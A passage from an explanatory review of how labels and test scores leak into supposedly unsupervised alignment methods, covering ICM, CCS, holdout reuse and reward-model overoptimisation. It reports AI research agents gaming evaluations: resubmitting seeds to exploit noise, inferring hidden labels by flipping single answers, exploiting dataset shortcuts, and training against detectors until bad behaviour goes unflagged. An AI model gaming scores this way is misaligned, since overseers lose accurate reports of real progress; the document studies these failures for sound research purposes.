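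Real gains are probably smaller. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to misjudge several answers in the same way, so its errors are not independent. The gain also depends on the model's initial accuracy. Wen and colleagues report that an unprompted Llama model is about 60% accurate on TruthfulQA, and a vote of five would raise that to only 68%. As ICM adds better labels to the prompt, though, each judgement becomes more accurate, and the vote raises accuracy further.

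### The published rule and the rule in use

Wen and colleagues state a different rule for TruthfulQA and GSM8K: two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct. For GSM8K, a program can apply this rule without any labels by comparing the final numbers in two solutions. If the numbers differ, at most one solution is correct, and if they match, both have the same label.

The rule does not suit TruthfulQA, which lists several correct answers to each question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of the answers were written as paraphrases of others. If "different" means differently worded, the published rule would forbid correct labellings. If it means different in meaning, somebody has to decide which answers are paraphrases. The leak may have arisen because grouping the answers by their labels avoids having to decide this.

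The two rules also reveal different amounts about the labels. The published rule allows five labellings of the four cities, either all false or exactly one true. The rule that Shrivastava and colleagues describe allows only two, all true or all false. Since the four answers plainly contradict each other, a language model will probably assign a low probability to "all true". That leaves "all false", the correct labelling, even if the model does not know which cities host governments.

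The account of the rule in use comes from Shrivastava and colleagues. They worked with the official code and used the same grouping for comparison. Wen and colleagues do not address it in the online discussion of their method.

The label-changing condition detects this leak only if the groups count as part of the procedure. If a checker treats the groups as a fixed input and changes the labels, the predictions stay the same. Even a checker who rebuilds the groups can miss the leak by reversing every label, because answers that shared a label still share one. The groups change only if some of a question's labels change and others stay the same.

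### How much the leak contributed

None of the published results isolates the effect of the grouping, but several give some indication of its size. ICM's lead over GPT-4o's labels is 9.0 points on TruthfulQA and 1.9 to 2.8 points on the other three datasets. GPT-4o judged each answer without the groups, so the leak could explain some of the larger lead. But TruthfulQA differs from the other datasets in other ways, and GPT-4o may be more prone to the misconceptions it tests. Applying the same groups to GPT-4o's labels would make the comparison fair.

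Two findings suggest that the leak does not explain most of the result. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on TruthfulQA, which also removed the leak, performance became only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues took a model's first guesses, made them consistent and trained on them. This almost matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA, where the groups alone were not enough.

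A small re-implementation by the programmer mychiffonn suggests the opposite. *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* left out the consistency step and got only 56 to 60% accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA examples, no better than the unprompted Llama model. Because the project used different models, it is weak evidence about the original result.

The leak did not affect the ceiling, so if it changed the gap between ICM and the ceiling on TruthfulQA, it narrowed it. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the rules follow from the text of the examples, and the match with correct labels does not depend on the TruthfulQA grouping.

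### What the safeguards could catch

Wen and colleagues had suspected a leak themselves. They tried new datasets, reran ICM on a file without labels, and had a co-author replicate the findings with separate code.

Testing on new datasets guards against a model that has memorised one benchmark. It also limits the damage from a fault in one dataset, as it did here. But a new dataset does not help if the researchers use its labels to form its groups in the same way.

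Removing the labels from the file stops the program from reading them during the search. If the program had derived the groups from the label column at that point, it would have failed. But Shrivastava and colleagues describe the groups as identifiers attached to each example. With those identifiers still in the file, ICM would have run normally and produced the same strong result, and the experiment would have seemed to have less leakage than it did.

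Rewriting the code independently can reveal programming mistakes, but it will reproduce a leak in the data if the second programmer starts from the same prepared files. Rebuilding the groups from the questions and answers, without access to the labels, would have tested for this leak directly.

### Simple methods on the same benchmarks

Shrivastava and colleagues also compared ICM with much simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of it make it work. The results raise a separate concern that the benchmarks were easy.

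The simplest method is to put a few examples with random labels, half "true" and half "false", into the prompt before asking about a new example. The labels carry no information about the answers, but the examples show the model what the task is and how to respond. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of that of a prompt with correct labels. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points over a prompt with no examples.

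In their second method, bootstrapping, the researchers ask the model for predictions, put some of them into the next prompt as if they were correct labels, and repeat. In the consistent version, they also resolve contradictions after each round by trusting the most confident prediction. The table shows how much of the performance gap each method closed, as a range across datasets. The gap for prompting is between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones, and the gap for fine-tuning is between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on correct labels.

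| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

This finding does not depend on the leak. Random-label prompts do not use the groups, and the groups for GSM8K and Alpaca come from the text. The leak affects only the consistent methods on TruthfulQA, and Shrivastava and colleagues flag those results.

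Random labels did not always work as well as correct ones. On GSM8K, accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct labels. On the Gender dataset, the model did worse with random labels than with no examples, but one round of bootstrapping brought it to the same level as correct labels.

Matching the ceiling is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared for the value of ICM's distinctive feature, its search for mutually predictable labels. Bootstrapping predicts new labels from existing ones, so it may increase mutual predictability without searching for it. Fabien Roger, who took part in the replication, was initially enthusiastic about the idea because a probe based on it came close to the supervised ceiling on standard datasets. The replication found that CCS did about as well as that probe.

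The ceiling was also low because Wen and colleagues trained on only 2,048 to 2,560 examples per dataset. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples of GSM8K and Alpaca, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by around ten points. The unsupervised baselines gained less, most of them nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. A small training run may mainly bring out what a model can already do, whereas a larger one can teach it something new. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM itself at this scale.

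The simple prompting baselines were also flawed because the original prompts ended with a space, which in Llama models' input usually comes before a number rather than a word. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy for prompts without examples, and improved it more for prompts whose examples had random labels. This flaw doesn't involve labels, but it may have made ICM's improvement over simple prompting look larger than it was.

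### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble getting ICM to work. With the official code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the Gender dataset, accuracy reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. The original ICM team confirmed that the settings matched those in its paper, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

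They did not report the 75% peak as ICM's result, because a user might not have the labels needed to know when to stop.

Further attempts are difficult because ICM requires so much computation. It has to recompute the probability of every label it has already assigned each time it decides on a new one, so labelling *n* examples takes at least about *n*²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. This took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

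Other researchers have had more success. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the opinions of groups such as Nigerians or Republicans, then gave a chat model the inferred labels as examples. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper. They kept one configuration for all models and datasets, with the original starting values for α and the temperature. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well with ICM labels as with correct ones:

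| Dataset | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (national opinion surveys) | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA (US political surveys) | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring (preferred style of reply) | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench (open political questions, scored by a language model) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score. This selection needs no correct labels and might protect against the kind of collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw, though the two studies also used different datasets. On the national surveys, ICM gave only about half to two-thirds of the benefit of correct labels with all but the largest of the six models. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it did worse than using no examples on three of the four datasets.

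When preparing the surveys, they kept only questions with two or three answer options, because it was unclear how to apply consistency rules to five-point scales. This filter does not leak labels, since a user can see how many options a question has without seeing anyone's answer. However, it limits the finding to questions with a simple logical structure.

Alizadeh and colleagues, who were not part of the original team, reported that ICM labelled everyday moral judgements with at least 81% accuracy on each of four models. This result supports ICM's reproducibility, but it does not show whether grouping helped, because they do not state which consistency groups they used.

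Another of their tests shows how the mix of labels can make a method look better than it is. They had models judge 8,094 statements that people of some identity have, or should have, a certain human right. ICM failed on 4.1%, compared with 9.85% for chat models. The test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so the desired answer appears to be "true" throughout. Labelling everything "true" would then produce no failures, which is the solution that mutual predictability favours when nothing prevents it.

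### Pairs that only labels can make

Pairing is a weaker leak than the TruthfulQA grouping because it reveals how two labels relate but not which label belongs to which item. Each pair in the Gender dataset contains one post by a man and one by a woman, so the rule that exactly one of the two opposite rankings is true holds. If the posts had been paired without first being sorted by gender, many pairs would have two male or two female authors and no correct ranking.

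The GSM8K test set has the same structure, with one right and one wrong solution to each problem. A method that is allowed to compare the two has an easier task than one that judges each solution alone. If a model's scores for right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of equal width, and it classifies single solutions with 70% accuracy, it will pick the right one from a pair about 77% of the time.

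Shrivastava and colleagues therefore did not enforce consistency on test examples when they compared methods, reasoning that a user may have only one candidate answer to a problem. They did enforce it on training data, where a language model can generate several candidates.

### Stress tests without the helpful structure

Apart from explicit groups or pairs, the benchmarks have other properties that also make labels easier to recover. They are roughly balanced, every item has a clear answer, and truth is usually the most noticeable difference between examples. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tested prompting methods and probes on them. Their results apply to ICM only indirectly, because they did not test fine-tuning and they replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which had produced similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources.

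The first tests added a noticeable but irrelevant feature. On GSM8K, adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most methods' scores by less than five points, while a remark that a professor had endorsed one of the answers changed them by more than ten. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how salient the feature is to the model, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' earlier finding that unsupervised methods pick up whatever is most prominent.

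Natural features can be just as distracting. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are unrelated in the test. When the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method's predictions agreed better with political leaning than with correctness. The exception was a combination of many probes, each using a different main direction of variation in the activations. It failed on online comments, where the prompt was about sexual explicitness and most methods' predictions followed general toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

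### Unbalanced data

The second group of tests changed the mix of labels in the training data. CCS did significantly worse when all the GSM8K training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. This is because CCS normalises the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, subtracting each group's average. If every solution is correct, "Yes" is always true and "No" always false, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. By the same reasoning, CCS should also have failed when all the solutions were incorrect, so the researchers were surprised that it succeeded.

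A more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences in which an AI system either does an administrator's task or tries to download and run malware. Developers looking for such attacks would have mostly safe examples. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, without any Ctrl-Z training data. The probe reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS with balanced data reached 0.75.

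Balance does not explain all of the difficulty. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds that performance on Ctrl-Z was already low with balanced data, because of irrelevant features such as answer length.

The way Ctrl-Z was built also partly reveals its labels. The experiment that produced it sometimes replaced suspicious commands with ones from a weaker, trusted model. Canavan and colleagues disclose that 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from the weaker model, while none of the malicious ones do. A classifier that recognised only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.79, since it would rank 58% of safe sequences correctly and guess on the rest. The unsupervised methods evidently did not exploit this fully, but a supervised classifier trained on the dataset and used as a ceiling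 could, which would make the unsupervised methods look worse.

### Questions without an answer

In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and intermediate scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

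relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

where *G* is the set of scores on mathematics and *X* is an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and on politics. If every opinion received the same score, in the middle of the mathematics scores, the measure would be 100%. If the scores for politics were spread out just like those for mathematics, it would be 50%.

Every unsupervised method and the probe trained on easy labelled data scored below 60%, although some of them ranked the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some other methods learned to tell mathematics from politics. Neither failure would have been visible on a benchmark made up only of questions with clear answers.

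## Scoring many attempts on the same test set

Test scores reveal something about a dataset's labels even when the dataset's structure does not. If a team keeps a change to its classifier whenever the test score goes up, the classifier may eventually fit the questions in the test set better than new ones. This is called adaptive overfitting. Burns and colleagues acknowledged scoring their methods repeatedly while improving them. AI agents can now score hundreds of attempts in a few days.

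### The best of 20 equal versions

Some of the inflation comes from luck alone. Suppose a team has 20 versions of its classifier, each of which would be right on 70% of all statements, and scores them on the same 200 test statements. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 · 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the highest of 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

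70 + 1.87 · 3.24 ≈ 76.

The team would report 76% for a classifier that gets 70% on new statements. With 1,000 equally accurate versions, the best score would be about 80%. With 20 versions and 2,000 test statements, it would be about 72%.

The real bias is usually smaller because the errors are correlated. Versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same hard statements, so an unusually easy test set raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, only the part of the luck that differs between them inflates the best score:

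bias ≈ 1.87 · √(1 − ρ) · 3.24.

At ρ = 0.8, this is 2.7 points instead of 6. Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner may lead partly because it is better.

### Working out labels from scores

A team can raise its test score much more by using the scores to combine attempts than by picking the highest-scoring one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no classifier. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question.

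With 200 test statements, half of them true, and 200 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 60%. The majority vote would score about 71%, because each submission the attacker keeps agrees with the correct labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Both would be right half the time on new statements. The inflation from this attack grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test items.

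If the scores are exact, the attacker can do this even more simply by changing only one answer per submission and checking whether the score rises or falls. Each such submission reveals one label.

### A reusable holdout set

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a procedure that lets researchers check many versions against one test set (a "holdout set" in the paper) without overfitting to it. The procedure relies on differential privacy, described earlier for labels. If the answers a researcher receives hardly depend on any single test item, choices based on those answers cannot fit the test items closely.

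Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the researcher's access to the holdout set. For each version, it compares accuracy on the training set with accuracy on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy, so the researcher learns only that the version did not overfit. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

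The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true accuracy until the researcher has overfitted *B* times. For *m* checks, the number of holdout items needed is at most of the order of

(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) · *B*.

Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the researcher can make very many checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting. However, the constants that this expression leaves out are large. For 100 checks, a budget of 1, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, the theorem's full condition requires about 5.5 million holdout items. This is a worst-case requirement, and a smaller set may work in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a test set of a few hundred questions.

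Thresholdout could also work for an unsupervised method, which has no labelled training data. Dwork and colleagues note that the proof holds for any initial estimate of the accuracy, so a team could submit its own guess instead of an estimate from labelled training data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt addressed the narrower problem of public leaderboards in prediction contests, such as those on Kaggle. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores each participant's best score. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

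With a margin of five percentage points, a participant can see only about 20 improvements, however many times they submit, which limits how much they can learn about the labels. Blum and Hardt prove that, for a suitable margin, the published best score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, with an error of at most the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score, whereas Thresholdout's covers every answer until the budget runs out.

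For practical use, they offer a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tested it against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels. The ordinary Kaggle leaderboard became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team of AI agents that share their scores is much like one participant with several accounts.

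Both algorithms keep the reported score close to the true score. The labels still influence which version of a method the team keeps, so the method is not unsupervised.

### Mild overfitting on public benchmarks

Contests and benchmarks of the 2010s showed less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The submissions scored slightly worse on the 3,600 public test items than on the 8,400 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The errors of the top 50 submissions were highly correlated.

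Image classification offered a larger test, because researchers had tuned models on the same public test sets for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) scored existing models on new images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Accuracy fell on the new images, which the 2019 study suggests were slightly harder. But the models' ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The newest models' lead should have shrunk if it had come from repeated tuning on the old test set.

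A possible explanation from Blum and Hardt is that researchers who react to a test score only when it is well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Large test sets, such as CIFAR-10's 10,000 images, also help. Alignment research may lack both protections, because its test sets often have a few hundred items and an automated researcher may react to every small change in the score.

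### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

The automated weak-to-strong study of April 2026 shows what happens without these protections. Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment but shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools.

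The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chatbot replies, where the task was to predict which of two replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The sandboxes contained no labels, but unlimited scoring essentially turned the test set into a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The methods themselves could still work without using correct labels. One of the most successful, with a PGR of 0.93, trained CCS probes and chose their sign by agreement with the weak teacher, so it avoided the leak in the original CCS evaluations.

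Some agents, however, exploited the scoring directly by training the same method with many random seeds and keeping the model with the best score. In an extreme case, an agent used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models and repeated the process, so each generation built on the luck of the one before.

The agents also inferred labels by changing single answers. They picked the five test predictions they estimated were least certain and submitted both possible answers for each, keeping everything else fixed. The answer with the higher PGR was correct. If a test set has 200 items and the accuracy gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, correcting one answer adds half a point of accuracy and 0.025 to PGR. If half of the five guesses were already right, learning all five labels would add about 0.06 to PGR. This gain is modest, but an agent could repeat the process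 for more items.

### Shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data

Wen and colleagues also built datasets for judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and tried to remove patterns that would reveal the labels. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty and used solutions from several language models. The agents still found patterns. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. For coding problems, the agents grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

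On the coding tasks, agents also wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked. This needs no hidden labels, and a developer could do it in real use. But the resulting score doesn't measure weak-to-strong training, because neither the weak teacher nor the strong student contributes to it. Anthropic disqualified entries that ran the code or chose the most common answer. Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues used only the chat data to develop methods and kept the other two datasets to check whether the methods transferred.

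None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. When they changed the environment to block them, the agents found new ones.

### Why caps on submissions helped little

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits.

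One possible reason is that the best-of-many bias shrinks slowly as the number of scores falls. Among equally good versions with independent errors, the best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations too high. With 20 scores, the excess is still 1.87 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54. An agent that already has one score can also infer each label with only one more submission, and an agent that has noticed a shortcut may need just a single score to confirm it.

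*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 account of work at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes similar behaviour in teams of four to six Claude agents that produced a couple of hundred submissions per run. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row to benefit from that noise. In a run where a language model graded an essay, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade.

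A reader of that account reported that the same thing happened with a cap on submissions. The reader had allowed Claude 20 submissions on an image-processing task and told it that the true goal was performance on a hidden test set. Claude still used the last 13 for variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, chosen by their validation scores.

### Why out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

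Researchers often use out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data, to check for shortcuts. Wen and colleagues included such data in the test sets, using problems from a different competition for mathematics and harder problems for coding.

Methods that exploited the shortcuts also did well on these data, probably because the researchers had prepared the new problems in the same way. If the most common of several answers is often right in one competition, it may well be right in another. If the same models wrote the solutions to easy and hard problems, recognising the writer helps with both. The out-of-distribution items also counted towards the PGR that the agents received, so the agents were optimising their methods for these items too.

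### How the ideas fared elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested how much of the progress was real by applying two of the agents' chat methods to the mathematics and coding data. They allowed changes to hyperparameters but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

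The coding result of 0.47 is twice the best human-tuned baseline on that dataset. Luck with the chat labels cannot produce gains on other datasets, so the best method is useful beyond chat. However, if the researchers chose the new hyperparameters by their scores, selection partly inflated these results too. The second method relied heavily on the predictions the student made before training, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics.

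The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved accuracy on a dataset of preferences about helpful replies by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full account describes it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method combines the teacher's labels with the untrained student's own preference between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. A single attempt with one method cannot show whether the agents' ideas generally fail at this scale.

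### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), changed both the task and the safeguards. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The score was therefore zero if the model failed to improve on any one benchmark.

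The agents made the fewest attempts on reward hacking (44) and the most on sycophancy (221). The best methods closed the largest share of the gap on reward hacking (96%) and the smallest on sycophancy (26%).

The two studies withheld different things:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents submitted | Predictions for each test item | A trained model |
| What they received | PGR, without limit | Scores on each benchmark they were improving |
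| Test inputs | Available without labels | Hidden |
| Data kept out of the search | Mathematics and coding datasets | One benchmark for each failure, and a conversational audit |

The agents in August never saw the test items, so they could not infer labels by changing one answer at a time. A separate user account held the hidden benchmark, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. Another model checked each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards.

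Agents could still benefit from luck. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, according to a version of the report with fuller appendices. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the reported method. The monitor could miss concealed cheating, although Anthropic notes that misbehaviour by the model running the agents still tends to show in its written reasoning.

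### How much of the August gains was luck

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their headline results are biased upwards, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks contain about 200 test examples on average. Suppose an untrained model and 150 equally good methods all have a true score of 50% on one such benchmark, and their errors are independent. The best method would appear about nine points better than the untrained model, closing 19% of the gap by luck. This much luck is unlikely because methods had to improve on several benchmarks at once. It could not explain the 82% on deception, but it could explain a larger share of the 26% on sycophancy.

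The bias also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could not revise them after seeing a score. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal. The agents' average includes only the best method from each long search, while the human average includes every proposal for that failure. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

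Chance variation in scores can also hide damage to a model's general ability. A method was accepted only if it caused no statistically significant fall on three tests of general ability, each with 200 or 300 questions. With so few questions, a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points could go undetected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A search that rewards safety scores may favour methods whose side effects are just too small for such a check to detect.

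### What survived on held-out data

For all ten failures, the method with the highest score during the search also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had used that benchmark to choose the method, so this is the best evidence that the gains were real. Some hidden benchmarks were more independent than others. The researchers tested deception on a separate benchmark with a different kind of incentive to deceive, but they tested power seeking on unseen games from one of the benchmarks whose scores the agents had been improving.

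Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each failure, and acknowledge that this made it a validation set for later tests. They applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also audited the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and a judge scores the result. On these audit scores, which nobody had used to select a method, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

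For two failures, they also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved almost all the improvement. On deception, the winner was no safer than the mid-ranked method, despite its higher benchmark score. Its lead may have been luck, or a real improvement that applied only to those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

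### Fitting a benchmark instead of its items

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains could disappear entirely on others. In an experiment on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark that the agents used. Of two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. In a larger experiment on disguised harmful requests, three teams had one benchmark each. Across 453 scored methods, every team improved its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the unseen tests was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

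A larger test set would not fix this. The methods had adapted to the kind of question in the benchmark, so they would probably do well on new questions of the same kind. Thresholdout and the Ladder do not protect against this either, because they guarantee accuracy only for the population the test items came from.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model how repeated scoring teaches a developer what a private benchmark tests. In each round, the evaluator draws *k* tasks from a larger collection and reveals them with the score. Using more tasks makes the score less noisy, but also shows the developer more of what the evaluator cares about. Suppose the developer initially expects the tasks that matter in real use. After *t* rounds, the loss from specialising in the evaluator's tasks is at most

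4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of possible tasks and *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any of them. With 100 possible tasks and five per round, this upper limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Truong and colleagues show that drawing fresh tasks from the same distribution does not solve the problem, and that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that earlier rounds missed.

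## Using one detector or judge both to train and to evaluate

For many behaviours that matter in alignment, such as deception or harmful advice, researchers have no answer key, so they score the outputs with a detector or a judge. Often they have used the same detector or judge to build the model. They may have filtered the training data with it, used its score as a reward, or kept the checkpoint that it flagged least. Its scores for the finished model are then not independent evidence.

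Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are bad. A detector flags 180 of the bad answers and, for simplicity, none of the good ones. The developers train the model until the detector flags nothing. Several outcomes fit that result:

| Outcome | Flagged answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 180 | 200 |
| All flagged answers became good | 0 | 20 |
| Half became good, half became bad in ways the detector misses | 0 | 110 |
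| All became bad in ways the detector misses | 0 | 200 |

If *b* is the number of bad answers and *r* is the share of them that the detector catches, the detector flags *r* · *b* bad answers. Training can lower this number by reducing *b*, which is the aim, or by reducing *r*. The developers measured *r* = 0.9 before training, but *r* may be different afterwards.

The label-changing condition also applies to detectors, with verdicts in place of labels. A detector is independent of a model if different verdicts would have left the model unchanged. Using the detector to filter training data, provide reward or select checkpoints violates this condition, but to different degrees. Choosing among ten checkpoints creates ten opportunities to favor behavior the detector misses, while training on the detector's score may create hundreds of thousands.

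Weaker overlaps can also distort a score. For example, the evaluator may be a different model from the same family as the one that supplied the training data, or a detector and its test labels may both depend on something irrelevant, such as answer length.

### Optimising against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a language model heavily for a reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model for the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

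The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the original. The gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

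Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, at half the rate of the proxy score. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better only within the usual range of lengths.

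Larger proxy models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. The experiment may still understate it, because the gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3 and could share errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people rate highly and what they want.

Later work has examined when the fall occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not cause a fall. For instance, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks all outputs correctly. The paper also describes a case that involved no training. A change to a prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating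 vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

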